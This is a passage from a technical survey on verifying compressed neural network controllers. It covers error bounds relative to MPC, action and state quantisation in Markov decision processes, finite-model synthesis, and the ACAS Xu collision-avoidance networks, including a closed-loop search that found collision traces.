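The second condition ensures that the system converges from there to the target. Close to the target, no constraint is active and the MPC law is linear. If the network is exact at the target and its error has Lipschitz constant $L_e$ nearby, the error at a state $x$ is at most $L_e\|x\|$. In the example, each step then multiplies the distance to the target by at most $0.5 + L_e$, so the system converges if $L_e$ is below 0.5. In general, the threshold depends on how quickly the linear closed loop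 converges. The region that the first condition guarantees must also lie inside the region where the law is linear.

The table shows the results for the six systems of masses and springs.

| System | Worst-case error | Permitted | Lipschitz constant of error | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| b | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| c | 0.283 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| d | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
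| e | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| f | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

All six networks meet the first condition, but it is a very weak test for systems a and b. The inputs are limited to between −1 and 1, so a network that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1 and would also pass. That is plausible because dampers bring the masses to rest without any control. Fabiani and Goulart also made the thresholds as large as possible by accepting a guaranteed decrease in cost of only 0.01% per step.

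The networks for systems c and f fail the second condition by a factor of eight or more, but in simulation they performed almost exactly like the MPC law. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a controller that fails one may still be stable.

The first condition can be stricter than necessary because it combines the steepest slope of the cost with the slowest decrease. Fabiani and Goulart argue that it is not conservative in one sense, since an adversary could prevent convergence by choosing an error slightly above the threshold, but this is not true in general. In the example, the optimal cost is proportional to $x^2$, and for states between −1 and 1 the condition permits errors below 0.375. But any error up to 0.5 keeps the state in that range, since $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 = 1$.

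The second condition is also hard for compressed networks to meet. A trained network is rarely exact at the target. Engineers can correct this by subtracting the network's output at the target from every output, which increases the worst-case error by at most the amount subtracted. Rounding inside the network is harder to deal with, because the error then has no finite Lipschitz constant. For a fully quantised network, the method can therefore guarantee only convergence to a neighbourhood of the target, unless a more precise controller takes over near it.

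### A sharper bound near the target

In the example, the first condition guarantees much less than the controller achieves. With an error of 0.01, it guarantees that the state settles within 0.163 of the target, while the true limit is 0.02. As the network improves, the guarantee becomes looser relative to the true limit, because the guaranteed distance is proportional to the square root of the error. Making the network 100 times more accurate reduces that distance only tenfold.

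The cause is the fixed Lipschitz constant $L_V$. The cost is steep far from the target and nearly flat close to it, but $L_V$ uses the steepest slope everywhere. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, replaced it with a bound that depends on the state:

$$|V(x_1) - V(x_2)| \le c_0 \max\{\|x_1\|,\|x_2\|\}\,\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

The guaranteed distance is now proportional to the error itself. In the example it falls from 0.163 to 0.024, close to the true limit.

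For larger systems the constants can still be large. Li and You computed them for a double integrator, a frictionless mass moving along a line, with inputs between −1 and 1. Their theorem permits errors of up to 0.0078. At that error, the constants guarantee only that the state ends up within 6.6 of the target, while the state can start at most 11 away. An error of 0.0001 reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.085.

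Li and You also keep the network within the input limits. Before training, they project each MPC output onto a slightly smaller set of inputs, so that a small error cannot take the network's output past the real limits. This adds no computation on the device, but it uses up part of the permitted error. For a single input with symmetric limits, the network must match its training targets to within half of ε. When each input has its own limits, it is simpler to clip the output on the device. Fabiani and Goulart note that clipping never increases the error, because the optimal input is within the limits. The projection is more useful when the limits link several inputs, since the device would otherwise have to solve a small optimisation at each step.

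A second method lets the permitted error depend on the state. If the error is at most a small enough multiple of $\|x\|$, the system converges to the target itself. Li and You multiply the network's output by a factor that is small near the target and 1 far from it, and train the network on correspondingly enlarged outputs. They still permit a small error at the target, so the system converges to a region of any chosen size rather than to the target itself. Multiplying by this factor should also help quantised networks, because it shrinks rounding errors from the hidden layers along with the training error.

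Li and You's main theorem gives network sizes large enough to guarantee that this accuracy is achievable, but they are far from practical. For the double integrator at the largest permitted error, the theorem requires about 16 million layers at the smallest width it covers, 729 neurons. The exact MPC law has only 115 regions. Li and You acknowledge that their sizes are conservative and smaller networks may work.

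### Testing the decrease in cost directly

The thresholds above assume that the largest error occurs at the worst possible state and pushes in the worst possible direction. For a particular network this need not be true. Schwan and colleagues therefore skip the error and ask whether the cost falls at every state when the network is in control:

$$V\big(Ax + B N(x)\big) - V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every permitted } x \ne 0.$$

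Here $Ax + Bu$ is the model of the linear system. In practice, the decrease must be at least a small multiple of $\|x\|^2$. A solver searches for the state where the network comes closest to violating this requirement. The search represents the network and both optimal costs exactly, using the same kind of binary variables as the computation of ε.

The stability condition can also be based on excess cost. At each step, the optimal controller reduces the remaining cost by at least the current stage cost. The network's action may have a higher cost than the optimal one, provided the excess is smaller than the stage cost. This allows larger errors far from the target, where the stage cost is high.

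Schwan and colleagues compared the direct test with Fabiani and Goulart's conditions on a double integrator. The conditions allowed a worst-case error of 0.167 for convergence to some neighbourhood, but only 0.001 for convergence to a neighbourhood small enough for the second condition to apply. None of the trained networks was that accurate, and the Lipschitz constants of their errors were generally orders of magnitude above the permitted 0.044. The direct test proved convergence to the target for most of the same networks, including some too inaccurate for even the weaker guarantee. It failed for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which Schwan and colleagues attribute to chance in training. The small converter network, with a worst-case error of 0.24, almost a quarter of the input range, also passed the direct test.

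The drawback is that the test requires solving a harder class of optimisation problem. The objective contains a difference of two quadratic costs, so it is not convex, and the solver has to branch on continuous variables as well as binary ones. The test took longer than computing the worst-case error for small networks, but it was faster for the larger ones, and the excess-cost variant was faster still.

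A falling cost also does not guarantee that every permitted start is safe, because the system might move to a state where the MPC problem has no solution and $V$ is undefined. The guarantee therefore covers only starts with $V(x)$ below a level chosen so that all states below it passed the test. For the power converter, the region that Schwan and colleagues could guarantee was far smaller than the one where the controller probably works. Their tube MPC design avoids this limitation because its guarantee covers every state where the planning problem has a solution.

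### Comparison with a reference system

Some requirements concern the system's path, such as how far an aircraft may overshoot its assigned altitude. If engineers have shown that a reference system, the ideal model under the optimal controller, meets such a requirement with some margin, they only need to show that the real system stays within that margin of the reference. The same calculation can account for errors in the model.

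Let $d_k$ be the distance between the two systems after $k$ steps from the same start. Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is wrong by at most $\omega$, and one step of the reference system multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $L_c$. Then

$$d_{k+1} \le L_c\,d_k + L_u\,\varepsilon + \omega, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_k \le \frac{L_u\,\varepsilon + \omega}{1 - L_c} \quad\text{if } L_c < 1.$$

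In the example, $L_c$ is 0.5. If the true growth factor is between 1.15 and 1.25 rather than exactly 1.2, the prediction is wrong by up to 0.05 for states between −1 and 1. With a network error of 0.01, the real and reference systems stay within 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 of each other. If the reference system never goes beyond 0.8, the real one never goes beyond 0.92.

Five sixths of this distance comes from the model. A perfect network would reduce it only from 0.12 to 0.10, so a better model could help far more than extra bits or training. The impact wrench, which settled short of its target angle, may be a similar case.

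The main difficulty is finding a distance measure for which $L_c$ is below 1. In a stable system with several states, two trajectories can move apart before they come together, so the ordinary distance between them doesn't always shrink at every step. For stable linear systems, there is always a weighted distance that does. For nonlinear systems, there may be no suitable distance measure over the whole operating range, even if every trajectory eventually reaches the target.

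## Rounded states and actions, and finite models of the controlled system

A neural controller reads its state from sensors with a limited number of digits, and its commands often go to an actuator that accepts only certain values. The resulting errors add to those from rounding the weights and activations. Rounding states and actions can also help with verification, because once the system has finitely many of each, dynamic programming can compute the probability that a controller meets its requirement.

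### The cost of rounding actions

Saldi, Linder and Yüksel (2013), in *Quantized Stationary Control Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, study how much performance a controller loses if it can issue only $k$ different actions. They replace each action of a policy with the nearest of $k$ fixed ones and prove that, as $k$ grows, the expected discounted cost approaches that of the original policy. Rounding an optimal policy can therefore bring the cost arbitrarily close to the optimum. The theorem assumes that the set of actions is closed and bounded and that the one-step cost is bounded. It also assumes that this cost, and the probability that the next state lands in any given set, vary continuously with the action.

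This last assumption excludes most systems without randomness. In such a system, a slightly different action leads to a slightly different next state, so the probability of landing exactly on the old one drops from 1 to 0. Adding a Gaussian disturbance to the next state removes the problem.

To obtain a rate, Saldi and colleagues assume that changing the action by a distance $h$ changes the one-step cost by at most $K_1h$. It may change the distribution of the next state by at most $K_2h$, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Let $M$ be the largest one-step cost and $d$ the number of components of the action, and place the $k$ actions so that every permitted action lies within $\alpha k^{-1/d}$ of one of them. The expected costs of the original and the rounded policy then differ by at most

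$$K\,k^{-1/d}, \qquad K = \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(K_1 - \gamma K_2 M + \frac{2\gamma K_2 M}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Suppose $K_1 = K_2 = M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that total costs lie between 0 and 10. For a single action between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 1/2 and $K$ is 90.5. Keeping the loss below 0.1 takes 905 levels, or 10 bits. For three components between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is $\sqrt3/2$ and $K$ is about 157, so the same guarantee takes 1,568 levels per component, or 3.9 billion combinations. Halving the bound takes twice as many levels with one component and eight times as many combinations with three. Either way, each component needs only one more bit, which matters little to a network that outputs three numbers. A network with a separate output for each combination is ruled out, because it would need billions of outputs.

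The constant $K$ is larger than necessary. By the performance difference lemma, an action error of $h$ at every step costs at most $L_Q h/(1-\gamma)$, with

$$L_Q = K_1 + \frac{\gamma K_2 M}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

because expected future costs lie between 0 and $M/(1-\gamma)$. In the one-component example this reduces the 905 levels to 275. It also gives a finite Lipschitz constant for the action values of an unstable system, which the formula that Maran and colleagues used often cannot. The price is that $K_2$ grows as the disturbance shrinks. For Gaussian disturbances it is inversely proportional to their standard deviation.

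Saldi and colleagues give an example to show that the rate $k^{-1/d}$ is the best possible. Its cost is the distance between the state and the action, so the best action copies the state. The example has unbounded actions and costs, which the theorem does not allow, but a bounded version works too. If the state is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step, its average distance to the nearest of $k$ evenly spaced actions is $1/(4k)$. With the squared distance as the cost, the average cost would be $1/(12k^2)$, so the error can shrink much faster as $k$ grows when the cost is smooth.

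### Rounded states without a bounded range

Rounding the state means dividing the state space into cells and treating all states in a cell alike. If a state variable has no upper limit, at least one cell is infinitely large, and the rounding error has no upper bound. Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025) therefore use an average rounding error in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*. They show that the finite model's estimate of the optimal cost is wrong by at most a constant times the average distance between a visited state and the point that represents its cell. The average weights each state by the discounted time spent there under the least favourable policy.

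Cells can therefore be coarse where the system rarely goes. Within a cell, the point with the smallest average distance to the visited states is their median, taken separately for each state variable. But the median depends on the policy, and a designer has to choose the points before knowing which policy is least favourable.

To get an explicit rate, Biçer and colleagues assume that large states tend to shrink, whatever the action:

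$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x_{t+1}\|^m\big] \le (1-a)\,\|x_t\|^m + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

With $n$ state variables and $M$ cells, the error is then at most proportional to $M^{-\frac1n\left(1-\frac1m\right)}$. If the cells cover states up to size $r$, their width is about $rM^{-1/n}$, and the states beyond $r$ contribute an error of about $r^{-(m-1)}$. Setting these equal gives $r = M^{1/(nm)}$ and hence the stated rate. For $m = 2$, halving the bound takes four times as many cells with one state variable and 64 times as many with three. If the states were bounded, the factors would be two and eight.

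The condition excludes unstable systems such as $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$, in which no bounded input can shrink a large state. Where the condition holds, the error analysis also applies to Q-learning, which learns action values from experience instead of a model. The designer then has less control over the approximation, because the exploration policy determines the weight of each state within its cell. Biçer and colleagues prove that the error still goes to zero as the cells become finer.

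### Imitating an expert with rounded actions

Saldi and colleagues consider a policy that rounds the right action at every state. A policy that learns from demonstrations faces a further problem, because rounding errors can lead it to states that the demonstrations do not cover. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses this case, which is common in robotics because models that predict one symbol at a time need discrete actions. An expert demonstrates $n$ runs of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 per step. The learner receives only the rounded actions, which differ from the expert's by $\varepsilon_q$ on average.

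Their main condition is stability. If two runs have the same random disturbances but different inputs, an input difference at step $j$ may change the state at step $t$ by at most $C\eta^{t-j}$ times the size of that difference, with $\eta < 1$. An error of $\varepsilon_q$ at every step then moves the state by at most $C\varepsilon_q/(1-\eta)$. Without this condition, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, as in the system that grows by 20% per step. Feedback does not make such a system meet the condition, which concerns only how the system responds to its inputs.

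For an expert whose actions are partly random, Cao and Xie also assume that the probabilities of the actions change at most in proportion to the change in state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the imitator's return then falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q,$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second. The square arises because a state displaced by about $\varepsilon_q$ gives the imitator a chance of about $\varepsilon_q$ of choosing differently from the expert. Over $H$ steps, the chance of leaving the expert's path is about $H\varepsilon_q$, and leaving it can cost up to $H$. With a constant of 1, 100 steps and $\varepsilon_q = 0.001$, rounding can cost 10 out of a maximum return of 100.

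A deterministic expert cannot meet the assumption about probabilities, because its action probabilities jump between 0 and 1 wherever the rounded action changes. For such experts, the choice of quantiser is decisive. Uniform bins keep the error of every possible action below $\varepsilon_q$. With these bins, the loss from rounding grows only in proportion to $H$ if input errors of up to $r$ move the state by at most $gr$ and the expert's Lipschitz constant is sufficiently far below $1/g$. This resembles the small-gain condition, under which a deviation shrinks each time it passes around the control loop.

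A learned quantiser chooses its levels to fit the demonstrations, so it may have a small average error on them but large errors elsewhere. Suppose the expert's commands all lie between 0.50 and 0.52, and the quantiser rounds these to 0.51 but anything below 0.50 to 0. The average error is at most 0.01. If rounding then shifts the system to a state where the expert would command 0.499, the device sends 0. Cao and Xie prove that a failure of this kind can reduce the return by a fixed fraction however small the average error $\varepsilon_q$ is, even when the system is stable and the expert is Lipschitz. With Gaussian disturbances, the fraction lost can still be of order $1/|\log\varepsilon_q|$, so reducing the average error from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ would only halve it.

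They also prove that rounding can cause a loss on the order of $H\varepsilon_q$ with any learning method that trains each step's policy only on data up to that step. To reach this rate without smooth policies, they propose also learning a model of the system. The device simulates a run from the measured starting state and applies the simulated actions to the real system without measuring later states.

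This works for deterministic systems but can fail for random ones, which the stated theorem also covers. Suppose the state is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step, whatever the action, and the reward is 1 minus the distance between action and state. The expert copies the state and earns 1 per step. The simulated states are independent of the real ones, so after the first step the device earns only 2/3 per step on average, however fine the rounding. Cao and Xie suggest simulating only short stretches, which would restore some feedback.

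### The probability of reaching a target safely

Many requirements concern whole runs, for instance "reach the target within 16 steps and avoid the obstacle". A finite model can turn such a requirement into a probability. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *NNSynth*, divide the state space into square cells and let the centre of each cell stand for all its states. For each cell $q$ and action $u$, they compute the probability $T(q' \mid q,u)$ of moving from the centre of $q$ into each cell $q'$. Let $V_t(q)$ be the highest probability of success from cell $q$ at step $t$. It is 1 in the target, 0 in the obstacle, and 0 everywhere else when time runs out. Working backwards from the last step,

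$$V_t(q) = \max_u \sum_{q'} T(q' \mid q,u)\,V_{t+1}(q').$$

The real system rarely starts a step exactly at a centre. Suppose the probability density of the next state changes by at most $L_\tau$ per unit of distance in the current state. In a cell of size $\lambda$, the density at any point is then wrong by at most about $\lambda L_\tau$. Over a state space of area $A$, the errors add up to at most $\lambda A L_\tau$. Success probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one step changes the result by no more than this, and $H$ steps by no more than

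$$\varsigma = \lambda\,H\,A\,L_\tau.$$

If the finite model succeeds with probability $p+\varsigma$, the real system succeeds with probability at least $p$.

Computing $T$ for every cell and action is the slow part. *NNSynth* first trains a network on an expert's runs, evaluates it at each cell's centre and considers only actions close to the network's output. If the best resulting controller is not good enough, *NNSynth* trains a new network to copy that controller, trains it further on the expert's data and uses it to guide another search. In one example, a robot had to cross a 20 × 20 area with an obstacle in the middle. With 1,600 cells and about 100 actions per cell instead of 441, *NNSynth* found a controller with a 96% success probability in 49 seconds. The established tool AMYTISS took 108 seconds and reached 93%. For the heating of five rooms, *NNSynth* took about 5 minutes and AMYTISS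 9.6 hours.

The 96% holds for the finite model, but the theorem does not extend it to the robot. The cells have sides of 0.5, and each coordinate has Gaussian noise with variance 0.75, so $L_\tau$ is about 0.149. The margin is then 0.5 × 16 × 400 × 0.149 ≈ 476, which gives no information about a probability because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take 3.6 trillion cells. The 96% is also hard to reconcile with the published model, in which commands move the robot by at most 1 per step. From about 8% of the area, the robot could not reach the target in 16 steps unless the noise moved it closer.

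Most of the margin comes from applying the largest change in density to the whole area, although the noise rarely carries the robot far. Comparing the two Gaussian distributions directly gives a much better bound. If their means are a distance $r$ apart and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of any event differs between them by at most $r/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. For the robot's cells, this gives a margin of about 2.6, which is still useless. However, a margin of 0.01 now requires 109 million cells instead of 3.6 trillion.

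The same comparison turns a worst-case output error into a bound on the probability of success. If a compressed network's action is always within $\varepsilon$ of the synthesised controller's, and $L_u$ is the Lipschitz constant of the system with respect to its input, the success probability changes by at most

$$\frac{H L_u\,\varepsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

If output errors shift the robot's next position by up to 0.01, this is 0.074 over 16 steps. A guaranteed 96% would become 88.6%.

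Sun and Shoukry average the success probability over all starting cells, so an average of 96% could include a few cells where success is very unlikely. They also learn part of the robot's model from data and treat the remaining uncertainty as independent noise at every step. A real modelling error stays the same from step to step and may push the robot the same way each time, but the computed probability does not account for this.

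### Compressing a synthesised controller

Solving the finite problem produces a table that may be far too large for the device. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, compress such tables without losing the guarantee. Their controllers must reach the target and avoid obstacles under every disturbance within fixed limits, so the guarantee involves no probabilities. For each cell from which success is possible, the table lists all valid actions.

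They train a network with one output per action, and the device takes the action with the highest output. Any valid action counts as correct, which lets the network choose similar actions in neighbouring cells. After training, they run the network on every cell in the table. Where it picks an invalid action, they store the valid ones in a list of exceptions, which the device consults first. Because this corrects every invalid choice, the combined controller succeeds from exactly the same cells as the original, however large the network's errors are.

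For a car with five state variables, the table takes up 47 gigabytes and the network 1.5 megabytes. The network was wrong in 0.45% of the cells, and the reported size leaves out the list of these exceptions. If those cells have as many valid actions as the others, listing them in the original format takes about 210 megabytes. Storing one valid action per cell would be enough and would take less than 40 megabytes, so the network and the list together would still be more than a thousand times smaller than the table.

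The guarantee holds only if the device rounds the measured state to the centre of its cell before running the network, since the check covers just the centres. After pruning or quantising the network, engineers have to repeat the check in the device's own arithmetic and update the list. Rounding states has also made it possible to verify ACAS Xu networks.

Majumdar and colleagues also compress the finite model itself, which takes up 364 gigabytes for a coarser version of the same car. One network predicts the box of states that the car can reach from each cell with each action, and another does the same backwards in time. The researchers measure the largest errors over all cells and actions and enlarge every predicted box accordingly. The networks take up only 488 kilobytes, but the larger boxes add transitions to the model, 53% more in the forward direction for this car. The synthesis may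 therefore miss some cells from which a controller could succeed.

### Distilling a policy when the model is unknown

All these finite models start from known dynamics or from data that cover every cell. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) instead start from a policy trained by reinforcement learning in an unknown environment. While that policy runs, they train a type of network called a variational autoencoder to produce a small finite MDP, a function $\phi$ that maps each real state to a state of that MDP, and a simpler policy that imitates the original. Standard software can then compute the simpler policy's return or its chance of reaching a target in the finite model.

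The guarantee builds on bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probabilities of moving to each class of bisimilar states. A learned model is rarely exactly bisimilar to the environment, so Delgrange and colleagues measure the mismatch with two averages over the states that the simpler policy visits in the long run:

$$L_R = \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|, \qquad L_P = \mathbb{E}\; d_{TV}\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

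The bars mark the finite model, and $\phi P$ is the real distribution of the next state after applying $\phi$. The distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference in the probability of any event. On average over the same states, the action values in the environment and in the model differ by at most

$$\frac{L_R + \gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the discounted probability of reaching a target, the bound is $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$.

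Only $L_R$ and $L_P$ have to be estimated from samples. The constant $K_V$ bounds how much the values vary within the finite model and can be computed from that model. To estimate $L_R$, one runs the simpler policy and averages the differences between observed and predicted rewards. Estimating $L_P$ is intractable because it would require many samples of the next state from each state. Delgrange and colleagues therefore replace it with a larger quantity, the average of $1 - \bar P(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), a_t)$, where $\bar P(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), a_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the observed transition.

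This replacement makes the bound very loose for random systems. If two next states are equally likely and the model is perfect, $L_P$ is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives a bound of 49.5 on a probability. To reduce the bound to 0.05, the model would have to assign an average probability of 99.95% to the actual next state, so the method suits systems that are almost deterministic in the finite model.

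By their formula, about 22,000 steps are enough to estimate both averages to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Estimating the discounted probability to within 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$ takes about 215 million steps, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ magnifies the error in the averages. Both counts treat successive steps of one run as independent, which they are not, so more may be needed.

The bound holds on average over visited states. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference in value between two real states that map to the same model state, but this bound is multiplied by the sum of the inverses of how often the system visits each one. If the system spends 0.1% of its time in each of the two states, the factor is 2,000. As with expected returns, discounting gives little weight to late failures.

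The bound limits how much the simpler policy's behaviour can differ between the environment and the finite model. It does not limit how much return this policy loses relative to the one it imitates, so engineers have to judge the simpler policy by its own computed return.

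## The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to an unmanned aircraft, the ownship, to keep it clear of another aircraft, the intruder. Researchers compressed an early version of its decision table into neural networks about a thousandth of the size. These networks are now a standard test case for verification tools. In closed-loop tests, the networks have turned the ownship into the intruder's path in some encounters.

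### The table

Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time $\tau$ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

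The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP) whose rewards penalise near collisions and unnecessary alerts. They then used dynamic programming to compute a score, the optimal action value, for each advisory at each state on a grid. Because of the penalty on alerts, the optimal policy allows a small risk of collision where removing it would require too many alerts.

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) explains that the designers shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores change smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers in just over 2 GB. Between grid points, the system uses the scores of the nearest grid point. The table was still too large for older certified avionics. *Deep Neural Network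 Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) considers anything below 120 MB small enough for those systems.

Storing only the best advisory for each state would save space, but the system also needs each advisory's score. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages the scores over several likely states before choosing an advisory. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores computed for each intruder.

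### From one network to 45

The 2016 network had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, which took up 2.4 MB. It chose a different advisory from the table in about 2% of the grid states. Decision trees of up to 100 MB differed from the table in more than 6% of the states. A method that merges similar parts of the table differed in only 0.34%, but its result took up 813 MB.

The network took about 50 times as long to evaluate as a table lookup, which was too slow for encounters with many intruders. Julian and colleagues first tried pruning, removing 2% of the connections at a time and retraining after each cut. Removing 60% doubled both the error in the scores and the share of changed advisories. They then split the table into 45 parts by $\tau$ and previous advisory and trained a small network for each part. The device evaluates only one of these networks at a time, which made this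 approach 3% faster than the table lookup.

The simulation results published in 2018 describe small networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each. The 45 networks that verification researchers use have 50 neurons per layer, so they are probably slightly different from the ones simulated.

### A loss function that protects the best advisory

In many states the action gap is small, so ordinary training on the squared error may produce accurate scores in the wrong order. If the true scores are 10.0 and 9.9, estimates of 9.9 and 10.0 change the advisory, while estimates of 10.1 and 9.8 leave it unchanged, although every estimate is off by 0.1.

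The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily if they pushed the scores towards a wrong decision. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version of this asymmetric loss. Let $e$ be the network's score for an advisory minus the table's, and let $N$ be the number of advisories. The loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} c\,(N-1)\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{if the best advisory's score is too low,}\\ c\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{if another advisory's score is too high,}\\ e^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

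They set $c = 40$. With five advisories, the loss is 17.6 when the best advisory's score is 0.1 too low and 0.01 when it is 0.1 too high. The factor $N-1$ compensates for the best advisory being outnumbered four to one.

In the original work, a network trained on ordinary squared error kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, and the asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%. That loss is still an average, however, and a 2% disagreement over 120 million states changes the advisory in about 2.4 million of them. Julian and colleagues report no worst-case error in the scores.

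The loss also does little to preserve the order of the remaining advisories. In 24% of the states, the network's top two advisories differed from the table's in identity or order. The order matters because ACAS Xu adjusts the scores during operation, for example to prevent a strong turn from ending too early. The asymmetric loss widens the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so these adjustments often failed to change the network's decision when they would have changed the table's. The researchers solved this by applying the adjustments before determining which advisory the loss should treat as the best.

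Another problem was a jump in the table. The designers subtracted a penalty from the score for "clear of conflict" if the aircraft had already started to turn and were still on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other. Far from the intruder, this score was about 0 where the penalty did not apply and −15 or lower where it did. As with the steering command that jumps beside an obstacle, a continuous network must be wrong by at least half the jump, here about 7.5. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the device compute it separately.

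### Simulated collision risk

Julian and colleagues compared the table with successive versions of the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. In a near collision, the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

| Controller | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
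| Networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Penalty computed separately | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Also trained with score adjustments | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first version of the networks had 25% more near collisions than the table it approximated, so compression alone can raise the risk. The final version had slightly fewer near collisions than the table. If every encounter is weighted equally, the difference is about 21 near collisions in 10 million encounters, which is probably too small to show that the networks are safer.

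In the 2016 simulations, the single large network also had fewer near collisions than the table, 1.27 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.55. The researchers attribute this to interpolation. The table's advisories change abruptly halfway between grid points, while the network's scores change smoothly and sometimes trigger an earlier alert. The table is optimal only for the discretised model, so departing from it can improve performance as well as worsen it.

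### Searching backwards from a collision

Simulations cannot rule out collisions in untested encounters, so many verification tools prove properties of the networks, such as that they always command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Each such property applies to a single decision, and a series of decisions can still end in a collision even if each one is sensible.

Bak and Tran (2022) tested the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, under conditions that favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the networks' range. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s. The test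 covers level flight, where both aircraft stay at the same altitude, and encounters in which $\tau$ counts down to zero.

The method starts from the collisions and works backwards. Only relative positions matter, so one can place the intruder at the origin, flying east. Bak and Tran divide the possible collision states into small sets. Four squares with 500 ft sides cover the positions within 500 ft of the intruder. Steps of 100 ft/s give 11 ranges for the ownship's speed and 12 for the intruder's, and steps of 1.5 degrees give 240 headings. With five previous advisories and the two vertical cases, this makes

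$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

sets to check.

For each set, the program computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. While the turn rate is constant, the positions and velocities follow linear equations, so multiplying the set by a matrix gives exactly the earlier states that lead into it.

Many of these earlier states are impossible, because the networks would have issued a different advisory there. To rule them out, the program divides the earlier states into cells, rounds every state in a cell to the cell's centre, and runs the network once at that point. It keeps the cell only if the network's advisory is the one that leads towards the collision. It repeats this for each of the five networks that might have been in use, one for each possible previous advisory.

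The program then goes back another second from the remaining cells. If no cells remain, that collision cannot happen in the rounded system. If the program reaches a state more than 60,760 ft away, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision.

Rounding can create collisions that the original networks would avoid. Bak and Tran therefore take a starting point from each path that ends in a collision and simulate the original networks from there without rounding. If the aircraft stay apart, they halve one of the rounding steps and try again. They prove that repeating this eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

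The method runs the networks without analysing their layers, so it works for any size or type of network. The rounding here applies to the measured state and leaves the weights unchanged. Several other tools have bounded the output error that quantising the weights causes in the same networks.

### The collisions

The program usually found a path to a collision within a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran published four complete traces.

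| | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing path | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 59 s |
| Intruder from behind | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 62 s |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 76 s |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s |

In the trace with the intruder behind it, the ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path. The networks then command a long right turn that takes it back towards that path, and the aircraft come within 254 ft of each other. If the ownship had flown straight on, they would have passed about 4,300 ft apart, as calculated from the published starting state.

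In the crossing trace, the networks command a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still collide. The starting state points to a bad sequence of advisories as the cause, although Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help because the ownship is slow. The range was long enough to avoid the collision. If the ownship had held the weak right turn for 14 seconds and then flown straight, the intruder would have passed about 1,200 ft behind it. Instead, the networks kept it turning right through 102 degrees, until it was flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which caught up with it.

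The trace with the fast ownship only just counts as a near collision, because the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when they lose vertical separation and the limit is 500 ft.

### Where the proof succeeds

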